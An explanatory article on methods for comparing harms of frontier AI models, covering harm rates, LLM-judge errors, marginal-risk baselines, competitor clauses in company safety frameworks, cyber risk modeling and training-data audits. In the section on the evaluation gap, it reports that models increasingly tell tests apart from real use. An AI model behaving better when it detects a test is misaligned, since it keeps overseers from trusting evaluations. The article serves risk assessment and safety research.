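# How studies compare the harms of frontier AI models, and what evidence they use

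## What a claim that an AI model causes harm has to show

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. They are trained on very large collections of text, images and other data, and can write, program, answer questions and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the scientific evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week. Claims of harm have increased along with the number of users. A researcher may report that one company's model gives dangerous answers more often than a rival's, a regulator may suspect that a chatbot is unsafe for children, or a plaintiff may tell a court that a product injured a particular person. These claims need different proof, but they all rely on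 some part of the same chain of causes.

### From training data to harm

The chain starts with training data, which shape a model. The model behaves in a certain way inside a product. People use the product, and some of them, or other people, are harmed.

The model is the trained network, and the product people use combines it with instructions, filters, memory and tools. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a product (their word is "system"), since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. The distinction matters for blame because a company can put a filter in front of a model that would otherwise answer a dangerous question, in which case the model has the fault but the product may not. If a company publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can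 download the model and run it without a filter. Two people can therefore test "the same AI" and honestly report different behaviour.

Researchers have different tools for each link, and a good result at one link leaves the next one open.

| Link | Evidence that bears on it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Training data → model | Searches of the data; statistical tests for whether a text was in it; training a model with and without some of the data | Whether the finished product shows the behaviour |
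| Model → behaviour in a product | Test prompts; deliberate attacks; tests of the product as sold | How often users meet the behaviour |
| Behaviour → use | Usage logs; surveys | Whether anyone is worse off |
| Use → harm | Trials with participants; incident reports; health and crime statistics; case records | Which earlier link was at fault |

Company documents can fit in several rows, depending on what they record. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this is undisclosed. A list of training sources is relevant to the first link, an internal test report to the second, and a file of user complaints to the last.

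A claim that a model causes harm needs evidence for every step between the model and the harm. For example, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which attackers with moderate resources use AI to collect email addresses, write malicious software and write convincing fraudulent messages. They need less skill and time, so they attack more often and succeed more often, and small firms lose money. A test in which a model writes working malicious software supports only one step in this scenario. It doesn't show that criminals used the model, that they would have failed without it, or that any firm paid a ransom. The firms that paid would not themselves have used the model.

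A hazard is something that could do harm, exposure is how many people encounter it and how often, and an outcome is harm that occurred. A model's tendency to give wrong advice about drug doses is a hazard even if nobody asks it about them, just as high voltage is a hazard even if nobody goes near the cable. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so estimating it requires some information about hazard, exposure and outcomes.

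### Total harm and the rate of harm

In a hypothetical example, product A has 1 million users over a year, 20 of whom suffer a defined injury. Product B has 100 million users over the same period, 200 of whom suffer that injury.

Product B has ten times as many injuries in total as product A. A health ministry planning treatment, or a regulator that can staff only one investigation, has good reason to start with B. But a parent choosing between them for a child needs the rate, which is the number of harms divided by the number of people who could have suffered one. The rate is 20 per million for A and 2 per million for B, so A is ten times worse by this measure. Much public argument about which AI is "more harmful" arises because one side quotes totals and the other quotes rates.

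Two common ways to compare rates are relative risk, which is one rate divided by the other (here 10), and the risk difference, which is one rate minus the other (here 18 injuries per million users). Relative risk is the better measure of how strongly the product is associated with the injury, but it doesn't show how common the injury is. It would still be 10 if the rates were 20 and 2 per hundred, which is 10,000 times higher. The risk difference shows how many more injuries occur for a given number of users. If the products themselves accounted for the whole gap, moving all of B's users to A would add 1,800 injuries a year.

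The conclusion depends on that "if", because A might attract people who were already ill, which would explain part of the gap. Even a real effect has to be measured against a stated baseline, and the risk that a model adds to that baseline is its marginal risk.

The choice of denominator can also change the answer. If A has ten times B's rate of injury per user, but A's users spend ten times as many hours with the product, then the two products have the same rate of injury per hour. Aviation regulators have long had a standard denominator. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Chatbots have no such convention, so a reader has to check whether a published rate is per user, per conversation, per message or per hour. A rate per user is also hard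 to interpret when the harm falls on third parties. When someone uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a person without consent, the victim may never have used the product, and would then be counted in the numerator but not in the denominator.

Injuries this rare also fluctuate by chance from year to year. A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. With the standard calculation for rare and independent events, A's 20 injuries give an interval of about 12 to 31 per million, and B's 200 give 1.7 to 2.3. The relative risk of 10 has an interval of roughly 6 to 16, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the gap. If the researchers had followed only 100,000 users of A and found 2 injuries, the rate would still be 20 per million, but the interval would run from about 2 to 72, and it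 would be hard to distinguish A's rate from B's. Confidence intervals account only for chance. If half of B's injuries went unreported, B's interval would be just as narrow but centered on a rate that was too low.

### Errors by the judge

Most comparisons of models count answers, since injuries are so much harder to find. Someone then has to decide which answers are harmful. The judge may be a person, a simple program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it correctly leaves alone. The rate that a study reports follows from both:

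observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

When an LLM judges which answers are harmful, the harm rate it reports includes both the harmful answers it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that marks 10% of correct answers as incorrect and 30% of incorrect answers as correct. The same algebra applies to harm. A judge that misses 10% of harmful answers and flags 30% of harmless ones will overstate the harm rate if the true rate is below 75% and understate it if the true rate is higher.

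The effect is severe when true rates are low, as they usually are for harm. If that judge scored two imaginary models, one that gives harmful answers 2% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time, the observed rates would be 31.2% and 36%. The second model's true rate is five times the first's, but its observed rate is only about 1.15 times as high, and most of the answers flagged for both models would be harmless. More test prompts would not help, because they would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. Lee and colleagues correct the rate with a sample of answers that people have labelled, and they widen the interval to allow for the limited size of that sample.

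The correction can fail because a judge may be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. Suppose the judge's specificity rises to 80% for the second imaginary model, perhaps because that model's harmless answers are plainer. The model's observed rate falls to 27%, and it now looks safer than the first model even though it is more harmful. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such differences in real data on whether exam answers were correct. He scored a judge by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. On biology questions, one judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 on those from Gemma 3 12B. A correction that assumed the same judge accuracy for both models produced a confidently negative difference on those questions when the true difference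 was positive. A study that ranks two models with an automated judge should therefore check the judge on answers from each of them.

### Description, inference and judgement

Even if a study's counts are sound, what it can conclude depends on the kind of claim it makes. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of claim, using an invented medical trial as an analogy. In the trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one.

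The claim that the first group survived more often is descriptive. It concerns only the patients in the trial, and the survival numbers are enough to establish it. The claim that the new treatment would keep more patients alive in general is inferential. It needs a defensible account of which wider population the patients represent, and a test of whether chance could explain the gap. The claim that the new treatment is superior is evaluative, and it also depends on side effects, cost and access, which a survival rate does not measure.

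The same steps apply when the 65% and 40% are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts to obtain a forbidden response that a judge counts as successful. "Model X complied with 65 of our 100 prompts and model Y with 40" is a description. "X complies more often with people who seek forbidden responses" is an inference, and it depends on whether the 100 prompts resemble what those people type. "Y is safer" is a judgement that assumes safety consists of not complying with these prompts, an assumption that Chouldechova and colleagues say is increasingly disputed.

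They argue that published comparisons often move from the first kind of claim to the third without meeting the two conditions that would justify it. First, the two numbers must measure comparable quantities. Nobody would accept a trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another, yet they find that comparisons of attack success rates commonly have this defect. Second, the measurement must be valid, meaning that it captures what it is said to measure. A researcher could define an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", measure it perfectly with a tiny confidence interval, and learn nothing about safety.

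In the invented example of products A and B, the two counts are the description. The inference is that A's users in general face the higher rate. Whether B is the safer product depends on things the counts leave out, including how severe each injury was and what good each product did. Someone who cares about the total burden on a country could accept every figure and still want B regulated first.

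### How weakly test results are tied to harm

Inferring harm from test results is currently the least secure step in such a claim. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" to describe how a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk afterwards. They describe an experiment in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. Another study, in a medical setting, found that models with strong test scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. This is better evidence than a laboratory test because real people received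 the responses, but an unsafe response is still only a hazard, and showing that a patient acted on it requires further evidence.

Ziosi and colleagues reach a similar view in their work on risk management. They argue that capability tests measure what a model can do, and that such results "alone cannot express risk". One reason is that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also shift the result. Most tests examine a model in isolation, and few involve a representative number of human participants. Companies nonetheless tend to base their safety rules on capability, so that a given level of skill triggers a given safeguard, whereas aviation and nuclear regulators limit the probability of an accident.

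Tests can miss danger or exaggerate it. They missed it in the warm models, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring. Tests can exaggerate danger when, for example, a model gives accurate information about a biological weapon to someone who has no means of getting the materials. Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to assess how much such barriers hold people back. A high score on a hazard test is therefore a reason to look for harm but a poor basis for estimating how much there is.

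Records of actual harm would be the natural check on such a claim, but Bengio and colleagues conclude that systematic data on how common and how severe the harms are remain limited for most risks. Public databases of AI incidents depend largely on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that the entries may be the events that drew the most attention rather than the most likely or most severe ones. These databases can show that a kind of harm has happened but not its rate, because nobody knows what share of incidents they include and they don't count the people exposed. Those counts are in usage data, which a few companies publish in summary form. Ziosi and colleagues list as an unsolved problem how to link records of where a model is deployed, how people use the applications built on it, and what happens to those people afterwards.

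## Choosing what a model is compared with

Marginal risk is the risk with a model minus the risk under a stated baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. Marginal risk is usually easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and data on them are thin, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). An analyst may therefore be able to compare two situations without being able to estimate the total risk. But the choice of baseline can make the same model look dangerous or harmless.

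Suppose that an attacker of modest skill who uses a company's new model has a 16% chance of breaking into a small firm's network. With invented figures for each baseline, the marginal risk could look like this:

| Baseline | Attacker's chance under the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Internet search only | 4% | +12 points |
| No AI, but any other tool or help | 6% | +10 points |
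| The company's previous model | 14% | +2 points |
| The most capable model already available | 15% | +1 point |
| A competitor's model with weak safeguards | 19% | −3 points |

The company could truthfully say that its model is safer than one already on the market, even though it quadruples an attacker's chances of success.

Internet search is a convenient baseline for experiments because researchers can give everyone a browser and only some people the model. A randomized trial of novices in a biology laboratory used this baseline. But real attackers can also download free hacking software or pay someone for help, which is why the no-AI figure in the table is higher. That figure is also harder to obtain because AI is now in use, so analysts have to estimate it from older records.

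A company can easily compare a new model with its predecessor because it can run the same tests on both. But if the predecessor was already dangerous, the comparison is weak evidence of how dangerous the new model is. The most capable available model is a better guide to what attackers would use if the company cancelled the release, although capability isn't all that matters to them. In the table, the competitor's model is less capable than the one above it but more useful to an attacker because its safeguards are weak. For a single injured user, the relevant comparison is with what that person would have done without the model.

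### The framework for open models

Marginal risk became a standard term in AI policy through an argument about open models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, an earlier policy brief by Bommasani, Kapoor and others had urged people to judge open models relative to closed models or to older technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned that advice into six steps for analyzing a particular kind of misuse:

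1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that exist without them, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk beyond what those defenses already handle.
5. Estimate how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
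6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases and reached opposite conclusions. The first was automated searching for security flaws in software. Attackers already had fuzzing tools, which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and a free toolkit called Metasploit. Defenders could use language models to find and repair the same flaws. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated this work with open models, and they judged the marginal risk to be low.

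The second case was sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. Older technology could produce this too. People had long used Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. But users could adapt open image models to depict a specific person, non-experts could then use the adapted model, and many such models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. There were also several documented incidents. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and that plausible defenses seemed hard. The marginal risk can therefore be large even when older technology can do the same harm, because a model can make the harm much easier.

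The cybersecurity result dates from early 2024 and rests on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. That assumption should be re-examined. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra is a closed model, so its abilities don't directly show what open models add, but they do show that the closed-model baseline has risen considerably since Kapoor and colleagues wrote.

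"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. It judged those six insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk to society, but did not call them wrong. One common gap was in biology, where open language models can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but much of that information is already on the internet. A study that ignores this can't show what the model added.

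A comparison with closed models needs the same care, because their safeguards also fail. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that the framework covers only known kinds of misuse and provides no way to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it isn't enough by itself to determine whether a developer should release the model.

### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

Kapoor and colleagues let analysts choose the baseline, and the choice matters more as the number of models grows. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from a 2025 workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the existing models that already do the most to enable harm. The paper reviewed developers' safety policies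 and found that they did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

Suppose the invented attacker had a 6% chance of success before AI, and each model in a series raised that chance by 2 percentage points, so that the new model, the fifth, brings it to 16%. Suppose also that the developer has a rule against releasing any model that adds more than 3 points. All five models pass if each is compared with the one before it, even though successful break-ins rise from 60 to 160 a year if attackers make 1,000 attempts a year. If the developer instead uses the pre-AI baseline, the second model already fails because it is 4 points above 6%, and the fifth is 10 points above.

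The arithmetic is the same if five different companies made the five releases, and each can then say that it added only 2 points. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the choice as one between fixed historical standards and marginal assessments. Williams and colleagues report that the Forum has warned of "risk creep". *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so naively dividing the total among them gives each a third to a tenth, which is a large share if the total is a catastrophe.

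The fifth release itself, however, added only 2 points of risk, because if the company had cancelled it, attackers would have used the fourth model and succeeded 14% of the time. A company deciding about one release needs that figure, but a government deciding whether to regulate all five companies needs the 10-point figure. It is a mistake to cite the 2-point increase as proof that the 10-point increase is acceptable.

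Even the figure of 2 depends on attackers keeping access to the fourth model. They will keep it if the developer published the model's weights. If the model is closed, the developer could withdraw it or strengthen its safeguards, and the fifth release would then account for more of the remaining risk.

A pre-AI baseline can also become outdated. If small firms improved their security after 2023, attackers without AI might now succeed 4% of the time instead of 6%, and using the old figure would understate what AI had added. To isolate the effect of AI, an analyst has to estimate how attackers would fare today without it, which involves more guesswork than looking up a past rate. The workshop paper recommends that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that drive risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

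### Clauses about competitors

Williams and colleagues examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organizations had published by October 2025. At least six of the frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models.

Anthropic's May 2025 version of the clause applied if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that it would add little to the overall risk, but it would also acknowledge that risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI introduced a similar clause in April 2025, under which it would first rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase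 the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause at the time.

The other four companies were less direct. Google DeepMind could adjust its security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Microsoft and Amazon measured what a model added to tools already available. A rival's model could count as one of those tools, but neither company described a procedure for matching a rival's safeguards.

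The argument for such clauses is that if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a careful company's safeguards take time and money but prevent little harm. In the invented table, an attacker who already uses the competitor's model succeeds 19% of the time, whatever the company does to its own model. A company that holds back alone may also lose business to a less careful one. OpenAI raised this concern again in late 2026, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), but this time it argued for shared safety standards, so that companies that take more precautions would not be at a disadvantage.

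Before a company invokes a competitor clause, it has to know what its rival's model can do and how well the rival safeguards it. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies have this information. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company knows less about a rival's model than about its own, and the rival may keep its safeguards confidential.

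OpenAI's later statements support this doubt. InfoCom reports that OpenAI cited its pause in training as a safety decision it made without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. That is hard to reconcile with a clause that requires rigorous confirmation. OpenAI also proposed basing common capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. However, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories.

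Even with perfect information, the total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues name three: attackers must know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. An attacker may use the best-known product, and weaker safeguards on it would then help someone who would never have found the alternative.

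The argument for the clause fails most clearly when the product harms its own users, for instance with bad medical advice. Suppose bad advice injures 5 users per million without safeguards and 1 per million with them. A rival without safeguards has 10 million users and causes 50 injuries, while a company with safeguards has 100 million users and causes 100 injuries. If the larger company drops its safeguards, its injuries rise to 500 and the total rises from 150 to 550. The 400 extra injuries would not have happened otherwise, because the larger company's users had no reason to switch to a more harmful product.

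Williams and colleagues also worry that if many companies have these clauses, the least careful developer can set the level of safeguards for all of them. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's slows any decline, but they could still weaken as the rival's do. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Comparison with existing systems can, however, set a minimum standard for newcomers. A principle in European transport regulation, for example, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A competitor clause can instead let an established company relax its safeguards because a newcomer is worse.

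Companies revise these documents often, so the clauses that GovAI collected may no longer be in force. Google DeepMind removed one such clause between February and September 2025. OpenAI's clause is easier to trace. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for its legal duties and said that its *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the clause, remained the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop that framework further. When OpenAI applied the framework to Astra in September, it still linked to the April 2025 announcement that sets out the four conditions.

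OpenAI's reported conduct that year was the opposite of what the clause describes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company had paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its own safety standards.

### From a capability score to expected damage

All of these comparisons need an estimate of risk on each side of the subtraction, and companies mostly measure capability instead. The research group SaferAI has tried to close that gap. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a procedure that converts a model's score on a standard test into expected damage, measured against a baseline with little or no AI. For cyberattacks, the core of it is a multiplication:

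expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, the chance of success to 3%, and the cost of each success by 10%, the expected damage becomes about $23.8 million. These fairly modest changes more than double the risk, and the marginal risk is the increase of $13.8 million a year.

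The procedure has six steps. Analysts choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method. They break each scenario into the factors above and divide the chance of success into the stages of an attack. They then use past cases and other records to estimate each factor when attackers don't use AI. Next they select a test whose scores can indicate risk. Experts estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve the test's tasks up to a given difficulty. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a distribution of annual damage.

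Dividing an attack into stages helps show where a model adds risk. If an attack has three necessary stages with success chances of 50%, 40% and 10%, it succeeds 2% of the time. A model that raises only the last chance to 15% increases the overall chance to 3%, so it makes sense for a defender to focus on that stage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It used two tests of 40 tasks each: Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws from programs that pay people to report them. With the best AI of late 2025, estimated damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase in amateur phishing. The estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted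 access to the AI, so they describe what a model could do without safeguards. Two products with the same score would get the same estimate even if one refused to help.

The experts' estimates are the weak point. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, made once before a discussion and again after it. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

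For the remaining scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five different cybersecurity experts. Where they could compare its estimates with those of the human experts, its probabilities were within 6% on average, but its quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

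AI appeared to reduce the damage in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. This was partly because the language model predicted that current AI tools would hinder these attackers. But its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the rare, very costly outcomes and so lowered the average. That part of the decrease comes from the estimation method and is not evidence that AI makes anyone safer. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

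The researchers published numbers anyway because specific estimates let experts find where they disagree. In a small check of the no-AI baseline, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that specialists can spot bad baseline figures, though the check involved one person and did not test the harder estimates of what AI adds.

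A better check would compare the predictions with later events. One of the models covers attacks that combine ransomware with a threat to publish stolen data. It predicts a substantial increase in such attacks per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. They also note that AI capabilities and criminal activity are changing at the same time, so it would be hard to attribute such an increase to a particular level of AI capability.

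## Evidence from training data

A model may be dangerous because its developer trained it on dangerous material. People often confuse three versions of this claim: that the training data included the material (presence), that the finished model still holds it (retention), and that it changed how the model behaves (effect). To establish presence, researchers must find the material in the data or infer from the model that it was there. To establish retention, they must recover the material from the model. To establish an effect, they must find out how the model would behave if the developer had left the material out.

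A model may have trained on a text, be able to reproduce it, or behave differently because of it, and none of these guarantees another. A model trained on a novel may be unable to reproduce a sentence of it. A model can recite a famous paragraph because hundreds of websites quote it, even if the developer never had the book. If a model learned a subject from thousands of pages, removing any one of them may not change the model.

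### Searching an open dataset

Outsiders can search a dataset if it is public. The best-known audit of this kind was of LAION-5B, a dataset from the nonprofit LAION. 404 Media describes it as more than five billion links to images on the open web, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, searched it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported the results.

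Most American institutions may not legally view such material, as an article in the AI Incident Database explains, so the researchers relied on hashing. In this method, a program reduces each image to a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. According to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023), they used a Microsoft tool called PhotoDNA and worked with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection to validate the findings. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reported that they identified more than 1,000 abuse images but had checked only part of the dataset.

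A match of this kind is strong evidence that an image was in the dataset, but a missing match does little to show that it was absent, because a new image has no fingerprint on the list. The audit's figure of a thousand images in five billion, or one in 5 million, is therefore a minimum, and the true share was probably higher.

The audit also doesn't show which models learned from the abuse images. LAION-5B contains links to images, so each developer had to download the images separately. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to prevent it. A developer who used only a filtered part may have had fewer or none.

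LAION took its datasets offline while it investigated, and Gupta (2024) noted in January 2024 that its homepage still described LAION-5B as under safety review. Fortune (2023) reported that the Stanford group wanted people who had built other datasets from LAION-5B to delete or clean them, and wanted platforms to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. Besides the audit, that last recommendation relied on how the model behaved and how people used it. Thiel was particularly concerned about versions that had no safeguards and that people often used to make abusive images. The audit alone can't show that the abusive images it found in the dataset gave the model its ability to make new ones, since a model might also combine what it learned from lawful images.

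A much larger discovery became public in January 2026. During 2025, Amazon had reported hundreds of thousands of items of suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States. Amazon found the items in data it had gathered to improve its AI models and removed them before training, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). The reports are therefore evidence of what large data collections contain, but not that Amazon's models learned from those items. Amazon said only that the material came from external sources, according to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*. Child safety officials complained that without more detail the police might be unable to find the perpetrators.

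By then, many people had misread NCMEC's statistics on generative AI. Its reporting form has a box for generative AI, and in the first half of 2025 it received nearly half a million reports with that box checked. A New York Times headline said that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet. A post published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society later explained that about 380,000 of the reports, at least 78%, came from Amazon. All of Amazon's reports were matches to known images of real victims, and none involved AI-generated material. The figure mostly counted what one company had found in its raw data, not what people make with AI products. Evidence of what people make has to come from the images themselves, as in the later count of pictures made with xAI's Grok.

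The totals are also a poor way to compare companies, because a company that scans all its data will report more than one that scans little, even if their data are equally contaminated.

### What developers disclose about closed datasets

Developers of frontier models rarely let outsiders search their training data, but two laws now require them to describe it. One of them, the European Union's AI Act, makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form for this summary, which it calls a "common minimal baseline". The first fields cover the provider, the model, the types of data, such as text or images, and the overall amount. According to datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's open-data site, the rule applies to models placed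 on the market from August 2, 2025, while developers of earlier models have until August 2, 2027 to publish theirs.

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, says developers must publish information about the sources and types of their training data, its intellectual property status and any personal information in it. The law lists 12 categories of information but requires only a high-level summary. The law firm Davis+Gilbert notes that the law sets no specific penalty for developers who don't comply.

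OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published documents by the deadline. Goodwin (2026), another law firm, describes OpenAI's as a short summary that touches on each of the 12 categories and Anthropic's as more structured. Neither gives much information about particular works. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic described their data broadly, without giving details about specific datasets. *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, reports that both companies said their data may include copyrighted material. Anthropic also said that it incidentally collects some personal information when gathering public web pages.

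If a company states in its training data summary that the data "may include" copyrighted works, a novelist learns almost nothing about whether it trained on her book. The summaries are more useful for general questions, such as whether a company trains on its users' contributions or on AI-generated text. Investigators can also check these public statements against other evidence.

xAI challenged even this much disclosure in December 2025, when it sued California's attorney general. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company as calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to the legal scholar Sokhansanj, xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech. The case had reached an appeals court by mid-2026. If xAI loses, it will have to publish only a high-level summary, although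 a court can sometimes order a company to hand over more detailed records in a lawsuit.

### How membership inference works

When the training data are secret, investigators can use membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text or image was in them. In an early study, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) trained a second model to recognize how a target model's predictions differed between records it had trained on and records it had not. The method worked against classification models trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon. Their examples included hospital discharge data, where merely showing that a person's record was in the training set could reveal something private.

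For a language model, the usual clue is the loss, a number that is low when the model finds a text easy to predict. Training reduces the loss on the training texts, so an unusually low loss suggests that a text was among them. A test of one newspaper article would go like this:

1. State the null hypothesis, which is that the developer trained the model without this article.
2. Measure the model's loss on the article. Suppose it is 1.2.
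3. Work out what losses to expect if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose that 99% of them would be above 1.5.
4. Set the threshold at 1.5, so that the test wrongly accuses the developer 1% of the time. This is the false-positive rate.
5. Since 1.2 is below 1.5, reject the null hypothesis and conclude that the article was in the data.

Some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never trained on them, so newer tests compare how likely the observed loss would be if the article were in the training data with how likely it would be if the article were not. These tests still depend on step 3.

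False positives can outnumber correct results when few of the suspected texts were in the training data, as with judges of harmful answers. Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, of which a developer used 100. If the test detects 60% of the used articles and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag 60 articles correctly and 495 wrongly. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag only about 10. A publisher who doesn't know the false-positive rate can't tell whether most of the flagged articles were used.

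### Why the false-positive rate is unknown

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody outside the company can complete step 3 for a large commercial model. The direct way would be to retrain the model many times without the article and record the losses. Outsiders don't have the rest of the data or the exact training procedure, and retraining would be prohibitively expensive even if they did. Researchers have tried three substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues reject each as evidence.

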